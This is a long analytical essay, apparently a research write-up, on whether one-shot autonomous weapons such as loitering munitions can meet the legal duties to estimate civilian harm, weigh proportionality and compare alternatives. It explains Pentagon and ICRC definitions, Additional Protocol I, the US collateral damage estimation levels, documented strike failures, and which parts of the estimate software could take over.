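# Whether one-shot autonomous weapons can estimate collateral damage and weigh alternatives before an attack

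## What a one-shot autonomous weapon is and what the law requires before an attack

A one-shot autonomous weapon finds a target with its own sensors and destroys itself in striking it, without human intervention after launch. The usual example is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensors detect something that matches a stored description, such as the signal of an enemy radar. It then dives at the target without anyone confirming it.

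The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires an attacker to check that the target is military, estimate the harm to civilians, weigh that harm against the military gain, and choose a less harmful option where one is available. Critics argue that a one-shot autonomous weapon cannot do these things and that using one leaves nobody else to do them. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the rules require and which weapons the critics mean, since people often group quite different weapons together in public debate.

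### How the Pentagon and the Red Cross define an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses almost the same words.

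The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, also describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensor readings fit a target profile, a generalised description such as the shape of a type of military vehicle, its heat or radar signature, or its speed and direction. So the person who activates the weapon does not choose the particular object it will hit, and probably will not know which object that is, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

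Neither definition depends on artificial intelligence. A very simple device can qualify, and a sophisticated one may not if it only navigates by itself or follows a target that somebody has already designated. The Pentagon's definition also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they can strike without the operator's input.

The ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive excludes them. The ICRC puts sensor-fused munitions, which carry sensors that detect a target and trigger the charge, in the same category as mines. Because a mine also destroys itself when it goes off, it is a one-shot autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, though a stationary one.

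Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study of the duty to verify targets, points out that these weapons are usually assumed not to make up their own sets of targets. An operator tells the weapon to look for enemy vehicles that fit certain parameters, and the weapon finds one. People have therefore made part of the selection before launch, and the machine completes it. In a draft of June 2026, the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons added a third verb, requiring the machine to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", but Sari argues that extra verbs do not settle which tasks people do and which the machine does.

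### Three weapons that resemble it

The Pentagon classes a guided missile as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if a person chose its target, even if the missile steers itself all the way to impact. This class includes "fire and forget" missiles, even those whose seeker locks on to the target only after launch. For these missiles to qualify, the crew must follow tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

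The operator's choice may also fall on a group, and this is where the line gets thin. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a chosen target under the U.S. Department of Defense definition, while a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from 2026, tests this with an awkward case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person has still chosen the targets. The directive gives no answer. (The White House ordered the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update it within 90 days; the wording quoted above is that of January 2023.)

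Remotely controlled loitering munitions are easier to confuse with autonomous weapons than missiles are. A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft that can circle and search before it dives, whether a person or software chooses the target. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 by hand and gave up control only for the final dive, although the munition could keep pursuing a selected target if the radio link failed. The Ukrainian drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 had more onboard software, which could adjust their path without a signal and identify and rank targets by computer vision. Operators still picked the final target groups on their screens. Both weapons were expendable, as one-shot autonomous weapons are, but people made the choice of target that an autonomous weapon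 makes itself.

A reusable armed drone releases its munitions and flies home. Usually a remote pilot actively controls it, which makes it what the Pentagon calls a remotely operated platform. Software could choose the targets instead, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon. It still wouldn't be a one-shot weapon, because it would survive its own strike and could return with unused munitions.

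A weapon's hardware does not always show whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets without help and coordinate attacks among themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether each drone attacks or breaks off. If so, the Altius has much of what an autonomous weapon needs, but its users operate it as a semi-autonomous one. The same airframe could change category with a change of orders, or perhaps of software, so claims about what a weapon "is" are often claims about how an army chooses to use it.

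### What armed forces use these weapons against

Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against purely military targets. The ICRC lists incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships as typical targets, and adds that most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Sari describes their use similarly, and expects machine learning to widen the range of targets and settings.

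That picture draws heavily on defensive guns and interceptors on ships and vehicles, which are not one-shot weapons in the sense used here because the gun remains after it fires. We would need further evidence before assuming that the reassuring parts also apply to loitering munitions. Israel's Harpy, the one-shot weapon with the longest record, does fit the pattern, having targeted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. But the ICRC lists "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions among the developments that are broadening the types of target and the situations of use.

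The clearest recent case is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that went into use in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. It works where jamming has cut off radio control and, according to Just Security, can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator at any stage. The description comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and there is less public evidence about how often the V2U has chosen a target alone and what it then hit than about what it can do.

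An older case has the same weakness. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. If the analysts are right, the drones autonomously attacked targets very different from radars and warships.

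Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded an autonomous weapon for offensive use, and no official statement that it has not. US policy does not forbid such weapons. The directive requires three senior officials to approve one before formal development and again before it enters service, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences against incoming attack do not need this review.

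### The rules that apply before an attack

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. The table gives the provisions in plain words. The right-hand column gives the entry that the ICRC pairs with each provision, taken from its 2005 study of customary law.

| Provision | What it demands of the attacker | Customary rule |
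|---|---|---|
| Article 52(2) | Attack an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it brings a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment | Rule 8 |
| Article 52(3) | If in doubt whether a normally civilian object is serving the enemy's military action, presume that it is not | Rule 10 deals with doubt; the presumption itself comes from the Protocol |
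| Article 51(5)(b) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Rule 14 |
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Rule 16 |
| Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and tactics so as to avoid civilian harm, or at least to keep it to a minimum | Rule 17 |
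| Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | Hold back from launching an attack that one expects to be disproportionate | Rules 14 and 18 |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Call off or pause an attack once it emerges that the target is not a lawful one or that civilians would suffer excessive harm | Rule 19 |
| Article 57(3) | Where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | Rule 21 |

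The right-hand column matters because the Protocol binds only the states that are party to it, and neither the United States nor Israel is. Customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law obliges them, also binds states outside the Protocol. On the ICRC's reading, nearly everything in the table therefore applies to every state, but its study is an expert interpretation of state practice, and a government can contest an entry. The case for a rule that binds every state is weakest for the presumption in Article 52(3). When there is doubt, the ICRC derives a general duty to assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, but it attributes the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol.

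Under Article 52, whether an object is a military objective depends on what it contributes to military action at the time. Some objects, such as tanks, fighter jets and military radars, are military by nature. Others become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, and may stop being so within the hour. The ICRC's examples include a hill, a hotel temporarily housing troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A civilian vehicle that an army has commandeered to take soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it is being used this way. This poses a problem for a weapon that works from a stored target profile, because the vehicle looks the same before, during and after that use.

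The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) concerns the harm an attacker expects, so an attack can be lawful even if it turns out terribly, or unlawful even if by luck it hurts no one. Expected harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, as when damage to a power station stops a hospital's equipment. The military advantage weighed against that harm must be "concrete and direct", which rules out speculative or remote gains. The article sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" harm.

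States disagree about how much of a battle to count when they measure military advantage. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and several others look at the attack as a whole instead of at isolated parts. The ICRC accepts a version of this. In its example, a force that launches loitering munitions at enemy radars as part of one coordinated attack on an air-defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the larger attack. If the strikes are not linked in this way, the force must weigh the harm from each one against the advantage of that strike alone.

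Article 57 turns these standards into duties of conduct. The duties in paragraph 2(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations, so the duties depend on what the attacker could find out and do. The duty to choose weapons with care covers the decision to use a one-shot autonomous weapon, since a different weapon might have achieved the same result with less danger to civilians.

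The duties also come in an order. The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so Sari concludes that an attacker must verify that the target is one before weighing the harm.

When a weapon can strike many times, lawyers have to ask whether each strike is an attack or the whole mission is one. This question doesn't arise for a one-shot weapon, because each launch yields at most one strike. Lawyers still have to determine when the attack begins. It might begin at activation, as the ICRC believes, or only when the weapon selects an object and dives. The answer matters because the duties in the table must be met before or during the attack.

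### The critics' argument in steps

What follows is a reconstruction that sets out the reasoning in its barest form. It does not reproduce any one critic's wording.

1. Before an attack, the rules require an estimate of the expected civilian harm, a weighing of that harm against the military advantage, and a comparison with the other options, including a different target and no attack at all.
2. A one-shot autonomous weapon can do none of these things.
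3. Once somebody has launched it, nobody else does them either.
4. Therefore its use breaks the rules.

Premise 2 would prove little by itself. An artillery shell cannot estimate or weigh anything, but nobody thinks this makes shells unlawful, because the people who fire them are supposed to have done both beforehand. The argument needs premise 3 to rule out that reply. It also depends on the unstated assumption that whatever people did before the launch is not enough.

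Taken at face value, the critics' conclusion also covers anti-vehicle mines, which wait for a trigger and compare no options. International law restricts these mines but does not ban them the way the 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines. Anyone who accepts the argument has to accept that it applies to anti-vehicle mines too, or explain how the flying weapon differs. The ICRC insists that people, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful, but it stops short of the critics' conclusion. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and that limits the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians.

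Premise 1 must be tested against military practice, because the way planning staffs estimate collateral damage shows what kind of task the law requires. Premise 2 combines several claims that could fail separately. The claim that a machine cannot make the estimate depends on which parts of the staffs' procedure software can take over. Any estimate also presupposes that the weapon has recognised its target correctly, and the example of a building mistaken for a factory tests that. Whether a machine can do the weighing, or needs to, depends on whether people can set a limit on civilian harm in advance and have the weapon obey it. Whether it can compare options depends on whether a single-use weapon can pass over one target for another, or abort. Premise 3 and the unstated assumption behind it depend on whether a commander's judgements before launch can count for a later strike on an object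 the commander never picked out.

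## How military staffs estimate collateral damage

The fullest public account of how a military staff estimates collateral damage is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). This document, Instruction 3160.01B, applies to all US commands. A later edition, 3160.01C, is classified, according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily. The 2015 text therefore appears to be the newest that the public can read in full, and some details may have changed since.

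The procedure comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, civilian objects or hazards such as chemical stores within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
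5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

These follow the duties in Article 57 closely. Trained analysts do the measuring and counting. They confirm that someone has identified the target, but don't identify it themselves. The commander judges whether the harm would be excessive.

The law requires an estimate of collateral damage, but it does not require this particular procedure. The Joint Chiefs write that the procedure should not be read as state practice for the purposes of customary law, and that it neither adds to nor reduces a commander's legal obligations. Crews firing tank guns or aircraft cannon need not use it, though they must still consider proportionality. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents its method as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework. A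 weapon would therefore not be unlawful merely because it could not work through the American steps.

### Drawing the hazard area

At each of the first four levels, analysts check whether there is anything civilian inside a circle centred on the target. They look up the circle's radius, called the collateral effects radius. The area inside the circle is the collateral hazard area. If it contains nothing civilian, they rate the target "low" and stop. Otherwise they rate the target "high" and go to the next level, where they can usually use a smaller radius in exchange for tighter restrictions on the attack.

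The radius covers the reach of the warhead's main effect plus an allowance for missing the target. That allowance combines two errors, the weapon's inaccuracy and the uncertainty about the target's location. Each error is the radius of a circle that contains 90 percent of cases, and the allowance is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if the errors were 3 and 4 metres, the allowance would be 5 metres.

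People just outside the circle can still be seriously wounded. At Levels 1 to 3, the edge marks the distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. The technical staff who compile the tables round the distances up to be cautious. But they calculate them mainly for rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs warn that effects can reach significantly further on flat, open ground.

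Moving targets complicate this because the estimate depends on the distance to the nearest civilian object at the moment of detonation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow analysts to draw the radius around civilian objects near the target's possible route, instead of around the target, and treat the ground inside as a place where a strike would rate high for collateral damage. Since this doesn't require knowing where the target will be, a staff could in principle map a one-shot weapon's whole search area before activation. The map would cover buildings well but would hardly account for people on the move.

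### Levels 1 to 4: from target validation to refined analysis

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call Level 1 the most important and complex step. It is now named "initial analysis", but an earlier edition, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), called it "target validation and initial assessment", which describes it better. The analyst starts with the target's identification, its outline on an image, the list of protected sites and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may attack and what they may attack. The process stops there if nobody has identified the target or confirmed that it is a valid military one.

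The analyst then checks whether the target also serves civilians, as a power station may, and draws a circle around it using the widest radius in the tables, which covers almost every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. Any building inside the circle counts, whatever its size, unless it is clearly uninhabitable. Finally, the analyst checks whether a hit could release toxic or radioactive material, start an uncontrollable fire or cause a flood.

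If every check is clear, the target is rated "1 Low" and the commander may use almost any conventional weapon. If there are civilian objects inside the circle, the staff moves on to Level 2. Some cases will need a Level 5 casualty estimate regardless of the results at the levels in between. These include dual-use targets, targets with human shields, and toxic hazards that the attacker cannot keep clear of the weapon's effects.

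Level 1 depends heavily on recent information. If the analyst has no image less than 90 days old, the commander must be told about the added risk, though a city under attack can change a lot within 90 days.

Level 2 applies only to guided weapons; unguided bombs and artillery skip it. The analyst doesn't yet need to know which weapon the attacker will use, because the radius is the largest for any guided munition of the same general type (single warhead or cluster of small ones). The analyst can measure from the outline of the whole facility or, if that gives a high rating, from each aimpoint separately. If the rating is low, the commander may use any guided munition of that type, with a few exceptions; otherwise, the case moves to Level 3.

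At Level 3 the analyst measures the distance from each aimpoint to the nearest civilian object and compares it with the radius for a particular warhead and fuze. A delayed fuze lets a bomb bury itself, or enter the target building, before it explodes. The ground or the walls then absorb many of the fragments, although the explosion still throws out earth and rubble. If the radius is no greater than the distance, the rating is low and the commander must use that warhead, or one with a smaller radius, with the fuze setting the analyst assumed. If the radius is greater and the civilians are in buildings, the analyst normally moves to Level 4. If an outdoor site such as a park or a group of tents lies inside the circle, the analyst must make a Level 5 casualty estimate. A mission that rules out the delayed fuze also requires a Level 5 estimate, unless the warhead has an exemption.

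At Level 4, the refined analysis, analysts assume that civilians are indoors and, again with a few exceptions, require a delayed fuze for bombs. The remaining danger is that the blast will collapse a building on the people inside. The analyst therefore identifies how each neighbouring building is constructed, or uses an average if that is unknown, and looks up the radius at which the blast would cause less than 1 percent structural damage. If the rating is low, the commander must use the warhead and fuze in the analysis. If it is high, the case goes to Level 5, though analysts should first consider moving the aimpoint so that the building is outside the radius.

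The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that Level 4 is incomplete because nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by a blast, even though forces in the field have seen it become a significant hazard to civilians.

These restrictions also create risks for the attacker. A bomb that explodes underground or an offset aimpoint may fail to destroy the target, and a prescribed direction of attack may take an aircraft over air defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore describe the method as balancing the risk to civilians against the risks to the mission and to friendly forces.

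Troops often don't have time for all of this. When a target may soon disappear, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate from the same tables and pass it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk, and they don't normally allow Level 4 analysis in it.

### Level 5: the casualty estimate

At Level 5 analysts stop looking for an empty circle and count people. For each civilian building or outdoor site that the hazard area touches, they multiply four numbers, and then they add up the results:

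$$\text{expected casualties at hour } t = \sum_i A_i \times f_i \times d_i(t) \times s_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the floor area of building $i$ across all its storeys, $f_i$ is the fraction of the building inside the hazard area, $d_i(t)$ is the number of people per square metre at that hour, and $s_i$ is the share of those people whom the staff expects the attack to hurt. (The American worksheet uses square feet.)

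The densities come from a regional table that lists building types, with separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Analysts can replace these figures if they have better intelligence about a particular place. The share is much cruder. It can only be 1 or 0.25, and the lower value applies to buildings that only the outer half of the circle touches.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A house and a school lie entirely within the outer half of the hazard area.

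| Building | Floor area | People per m², day | People per m², night | Share hurt | Casualties, day | Casualties, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 400 m² | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| School | 1,000 m² | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 52 | 2 |

The house holds 400 × 0.02 = 8 people, and a casualty rate of one quarter gives an estimate of 2 casualties. At the same rate, the estimate for the school is 50 casualties by day, when it holds 200 people, and none when it is empty.

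The arithmetic is simple, so the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on the inputs. Suppose that families who have fled the fighting are sleeping in the school, in the same number as the pupils there by day. A night attack would then cause 52 casualties, but staff who didn't know about the families would still calculate 2. Or suppose the school stood slightly nearer, so that the inner half of the circle touched it. Its share would rise from 0.25 to 1, and its daytime casualties from 50 to 200.

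Analysts then add any known human shields and the casualties that specialist agencies predict from toxic clouds, health hazards or floods. If the target is a dual-use facility, they count the people inside as civilians unless they have more specific intelligence. They round the total up, and the Joint Chiefs insist that nobody should present it as a precise "casualty count".

### The cutoff value and why the Pentagon dropped it

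Under the 2015 edition, the commander's staff compared the total with the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number the rules of engagement set for an operation. A total at or below the cutoff made the target "5 Low". A higher total made it "5 High", and the attack needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated that authority. If the cutoff were 10, the target beside the school would be "5 Low" with the restriction "Night attack only".

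At Level 5, a strike likely to cause 29 civilian casualties would still have rated "low" if the value was 30. The value determined who had to make the decision. It did not separate lawful attacks from unlawful ones, because it left out the military advantage of the particular strike.

Defense Daily traces the idea to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. Peter Gersten, then in charge of a Predator drone operations cell, recalled that the crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to a car. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were fighters. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on a numerical limit in advance, which commanders could cite in answer to such objections. By this account, the limit's first purpose was to let commanders strike.

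The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. It also varied with the person targeted. Gersten gave 30 for Osama bin Laden and zero as typical for a low-level commander.

The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman said it had not found them "to be either effective or useful". Gersten's later experience as a senior officer in the campaign against Islamic State gives this some support. Whenever he asked for permission to exceed the value, the head of Central Command told him to do as he saw fit. However, this is one officer's recollection, and it doesn't cover strikes for which officers never asked permission. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the value of zero went far beyond what the law demands and prolonged the war, which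 gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

People who investigate civilian harm mostly regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said the values had forced commanders to discuss how much harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. He may well be right, but he gave no figures, and commanders may have had higher values in the heaviest fighting, where more civilians would have died anyway. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, made the more basic objection that a limit on predicted deaths is of little use if nobody can trust the prediction.

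### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several exclusions from the method. It does not account for passers-by whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as people walking down a street or driving along a road, although analysts should study a place's daily routine to find gatherings of civilians. The method also assumes that the weapon works as designed, so it does not account for guidance failures.

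Estimates also exclude secondary explosions, in which the strike sets off fuel or ammunition on the ground. These can do more damage than the bomb itself. The Intercept (2022) obtained documents on an airstrike against an Islamic State car-bomb factory and weapons cache at Hawija in Iraq. The estimate had named a shed as the only civilian structure the weapons would affect, but the explosion damaged the surrounding neighbourhood. The military's chief of targets thought nobody could have predicted the scale of the damage, and wrote that "secondary effects are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy." This is hard to accept as a full excuse, because even if the size of the explosion was unpredictable, a bomb factory could be expected to contain explosives. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to stay aware of the extra risk, but leave it to their judgement instead of including it in the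 estimate.

Wrong intelligence makes the estimate unreliable, because the analyst takes the identification of the target as given. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) cites two American strikes on Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan in which the missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them.

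A strike that cuts off electricity or water can cause people to fall ill or die in the following weeks, perhaps far from the explosion. Writers on civilian harm call this "reverberating" harm. The special checks at Level 1 cover some delayed harm, including floods and toxic releases, but the casualty worksheet has no line for patients in a hospital without power. If the target is a power station, analysts count the people inside it but not those who depend on it. If a strike near a transmission line can't avoid damaging it, and there are no other concerns, the rating is "5 Low".

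The worksheet's total omits foreseeable indirect harm, which the proportionality rule covers. A commander can consider that harm separately, but a weapon with a preset harm limit based on the total would leave it out unless someone had allowed for it beforehand.

### How estimates compare with the harm found afterwards

The US military does not appear to check its predictions against results routinely. A 2010 study for the Joint Staff recommended using real-world data to validate the process, but a 2018 follow-up study found that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data", as quoted in Defense Daily. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the 2018 study and also worked on the 2010 one, thought the estimates could be too high or too low. Where they are too high, better estimates would give commanders more freedom.

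The Pentagon answered that it regularly updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, and that so many things affect civilian casualties that statistics on a single estimation tool are generally impractical. Lewis strongly disagreed, and said that researchers already see differences between predicted and actual harm. Garlasco added that American forces in Afghanistan had stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in 2015. Even the population data could be poor. Garlasco's team had used old census figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

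The largest body of evidence comes from the military's files. The journalist Azmat Khan sued for the records of civilian casualty assessments in Iraq and Syria and received more than 1,300 of them, covering September 2014 to January 2018. In just over 200 cases, officials had found it more likely than not that a strike had harmed civilians. They had rejected about 1,100 other allegations as "non-credible". The files often include the estimate made before the strike, so readers can compare it with what the military later accepted. Khan also reported from the sites of 60 accepted incidents and about three dozen others. At 35 sites, she could find the exact point of impact and interview survivors and witnesses.

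The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), which presents these findings, concludes that the bombs hit their targets with near-perfect accuracy but the predictions of danger to civilians were often wrong. One recurring cause was confirmation bias: once people believed a building belonged to the enemy, they read what they saw there as further proof. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a legal article that Khan co-wrote, draws on the same records. The military found that misidentification played a part in 4 percent of the incidents it accepted, but it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents at the sites reporters visited. This gap suggests that reviews done from a desk miss such mistakes, but it does not give a reliable error rate for the military's reviews because the visited sites were not a random sample.

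Other inquiries found similar causes. Military Times (2022) reports that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, identified conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the major causes of civilian casualties in the battle for Raqqa, Syria. RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on several thousand incidents from military operations. It describes forces that focused on the target and missed civilians who had come near it, and others that missed small changes since the estimate, such as extra vehicles beside a building. It proposes software that would check for both nearby civilians and such changes.

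The strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how several of these failures can combine. An American aircraft bombed a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. According to the Pentagon, the bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily, citing the investigation files, reports that bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Planners skipped even an informal estimate because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier observation had suggested that probably few civilians were inside. The general who approved the strike did not know about the people in the building, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

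A formal estimate might not have changed much. The standard density figures describe how people ordinarily use a building, so they don't account for a hundred people sheltering in a house from a battle. Unless someone had seen them go in, the formula would probably have produced a low estimate. It would also have left out the planted explosives.

We can't tell from this how often the estimates are right. The files that Khan obtained start from allegations of harm, so they leave out strikes after which nobody complained, including those where the staff correctly predicted no casualties. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, by authors who have served in military operations, argues that critics of the American record distort the sense of scale by studying the operations that went wrong. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the estimates are good. There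 is also a bias in the other direction, because the military rejected some allegations that later turned out to be true.

Even the number of civilians killed is disputed. The Cipher Brief reports that in January 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged 1,190 civilian deaths from US airstrikes in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while Airwars put the figure at 7,200 or more. Anyone checking collateral damage estimates against the death toll would get very different results depending on which count they used.

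The written procedure for collecting such data has improved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019) sets out how staffs should assess collateral damage after a strike. However, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment from 2022, found that people sometimes treat this work as secondary to preventing harm beforehand, although it is how a force learns from its errors. A proper test would send investigators to the sites of a random sample of strikes, including strikes that appeared to cause no collateral damage, and compare their findings with the original estimates. No such comparison appears to be public.

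## Which parts of the estimate can be automated

Software already does much of the calculation in a collateral damage estimate, and the philosopher Zając (2023) argues that it could do all of it. Following the legal scholar Amoroso, he divides the proportionality judgment into three tasks: estimating the damage, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the damage would be excessive. He argues that a machine can do the first because it is "physics, not ethics", and he leaves the other two to people.

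The argument rests on two claims. The first is that whoever weighs an estimate need not have made it. Commanders already rely on figures from analysts and software. If a valid judgment required doing the calculation oneself, lawyers and ethicists could rarely judge whether an attack was excessive, since few of them can calculate a bomb's effect on a building. The second claim is that reliable estimation methods exist and already run as software. According to Zając, even critics of autonomous weapons such as Amoroso don't dispute that a machine could get the basic estimate right.

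The claim about dividing the work is convincing and describes how headquarters already operate. The claim about software needs more care, because an estimate combines several tasks and only one of them, predicting the blast and fragments, is really physics. The others are mapping the buildings, working out how many people are there, and noticing what has changed since the area was last observed.

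### Blast and fragments

Software is best at calculating the probable damage from an attack. *Warriors and War Algorithms* (Thorne, 2020), a paper by a US Air Force officer, describes the routine. An analyst enters a warhead, a guidance system, a fuze setting and a description of the target. The program simulates the attack hundreds of times, usually with random variations (the Monte Carlo method), and calculates the probable damage to the target. A second program then calculates the danger to the surrounding area. If the commander finds the danger too great, the analyst moves the aimpoint or changes the weapon and starts again.

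Analysts working this way tend to stop at the first solution that is good enough. Thorne expects better software to find the least harmful one instead. That would benefit civilians and requires no new physics.

The United States has since combined these programs. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report on fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a package that locates the target in three dimensions, helps choose the weapon and runs DCiDE, the collateral damage tool. About 18,000 accounts have access to the wider family of tools. In the same year, the developers updated DCiDE to match Instruction 3160.01E, so the Joint Chiefs have revised their method more than once since the public 2015 text.

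This part of the estimate relies mostly on data that engineers can measure, such as the warhead's fragments, the soil and the construction of the walls. They can find the error in a prediction by detonating a weapon and comparing the results. NSWCDD (2021), a US Navy weapons research centre, described setting off a 500-pound bomb beneath a concrete-block building of about 230 square metres, one of eight such tests in less than a year. The same programme later buried a munition under a two-storey building and, according to DOT&E, used the results to improve predictions of the amount, weight and speed of flying debris. The Joint Chiefs admitted that their tables left out the debris hazard.

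Real strikes could provide a further check. The group that makes the tools now collects mission reports, planning data and video from strikes in a database, partly to validate its weaponeering software, which predicts what a given weapon and aimpoint will do to a target. This may eventually answer part of the complaint that nobody calibrates the estimates, but not all of it, because video from the air shows little about who was inside nearby buildings.

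Even the physical calculation sometimes depends on intelligence. The Pentagon has software that predicts how a toxic cloud would spread from a bombed chemical plant, but Thorne notes that its accuracy is limited by what the attacker knows about the chemicals inside and the local weather.

### The map of buildings

DCiDE compares the weapon's reach with the locations of civilian buildings around the target, which it imports from intelligence databases. When Thorne was writing, those databases held mainly military sites, and an analyst had to find and label many of the civilian ones by eye, usually in a hurry. US Central Command told Defense Daily that the estimation method is not an algorithm and that tools such as DCiDE need "direct input from trained analysts".

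Drawing the outlines is a good candidate for automation. Thorne describes a US research programme that aimed to build three-dimensional models of structures automatically from satellite and aerial images, because handmade models were accurate but slow to produce. A survey team can also check such a map easily by visiting a sample of districts and counting the buildings that the software missed, misplaced or gave the wrong height.

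A building's use is much harder to determine from an image. Lewis and Ilachinski give the example of a warehouse that has become a religious centre. Its outline hasn't changed, and an estimate that still treats it as a warehouse will be wrong however precise the coordinates are. Software can help where there is a visible sign. They propose a program that would recognise the red cross, the red crescent and other protective emblems and alert the operator, and they report that Australian forces have field-tested the idea. But an emblem can be too weathered to recognise, and most buildings full of civilians don't have one.

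Zając insists that an attacker must count the people a strike may kill indirectly by hitting a power station, waterworks or hospital. These sites rarely move, so he proposes that a staff list them and store the list in the weapon's memory with restrictions on striking at or near them. This is a sensible solution, partly because nobody has to estimate how many patients would die in a power cut if the weapon may not hit the power station.

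Someone still has to compile the list. Lewis and Ilachinski found that armed forces often fail to consider critical infrastructure when they plan strikes, and that some of it, such as a sewer system, may not be visible from above. Zając adds that a defender who relocates a hospital should tell the enemy. That may work for hospitals, but the list won't include families who moved into a basement the night before an attack.

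### The number of people

Counting the occupants means forecasting how people behave in places where war has disrupted their behaviour. "Physics, not ethics" is no longer a good description at this step, because such a forecast is neither.

The American figures often come from LandScan, a global population dataset that combines census data, satellite images and geography. As Thorne described it in 2020, LandScan had a resolution of one kilometre, was updated once a year and reflected peacetime habits. A square kilometre of a town can contain hundreds of houses, and an average over all of them doesn't show which one forty people are sheltering in.

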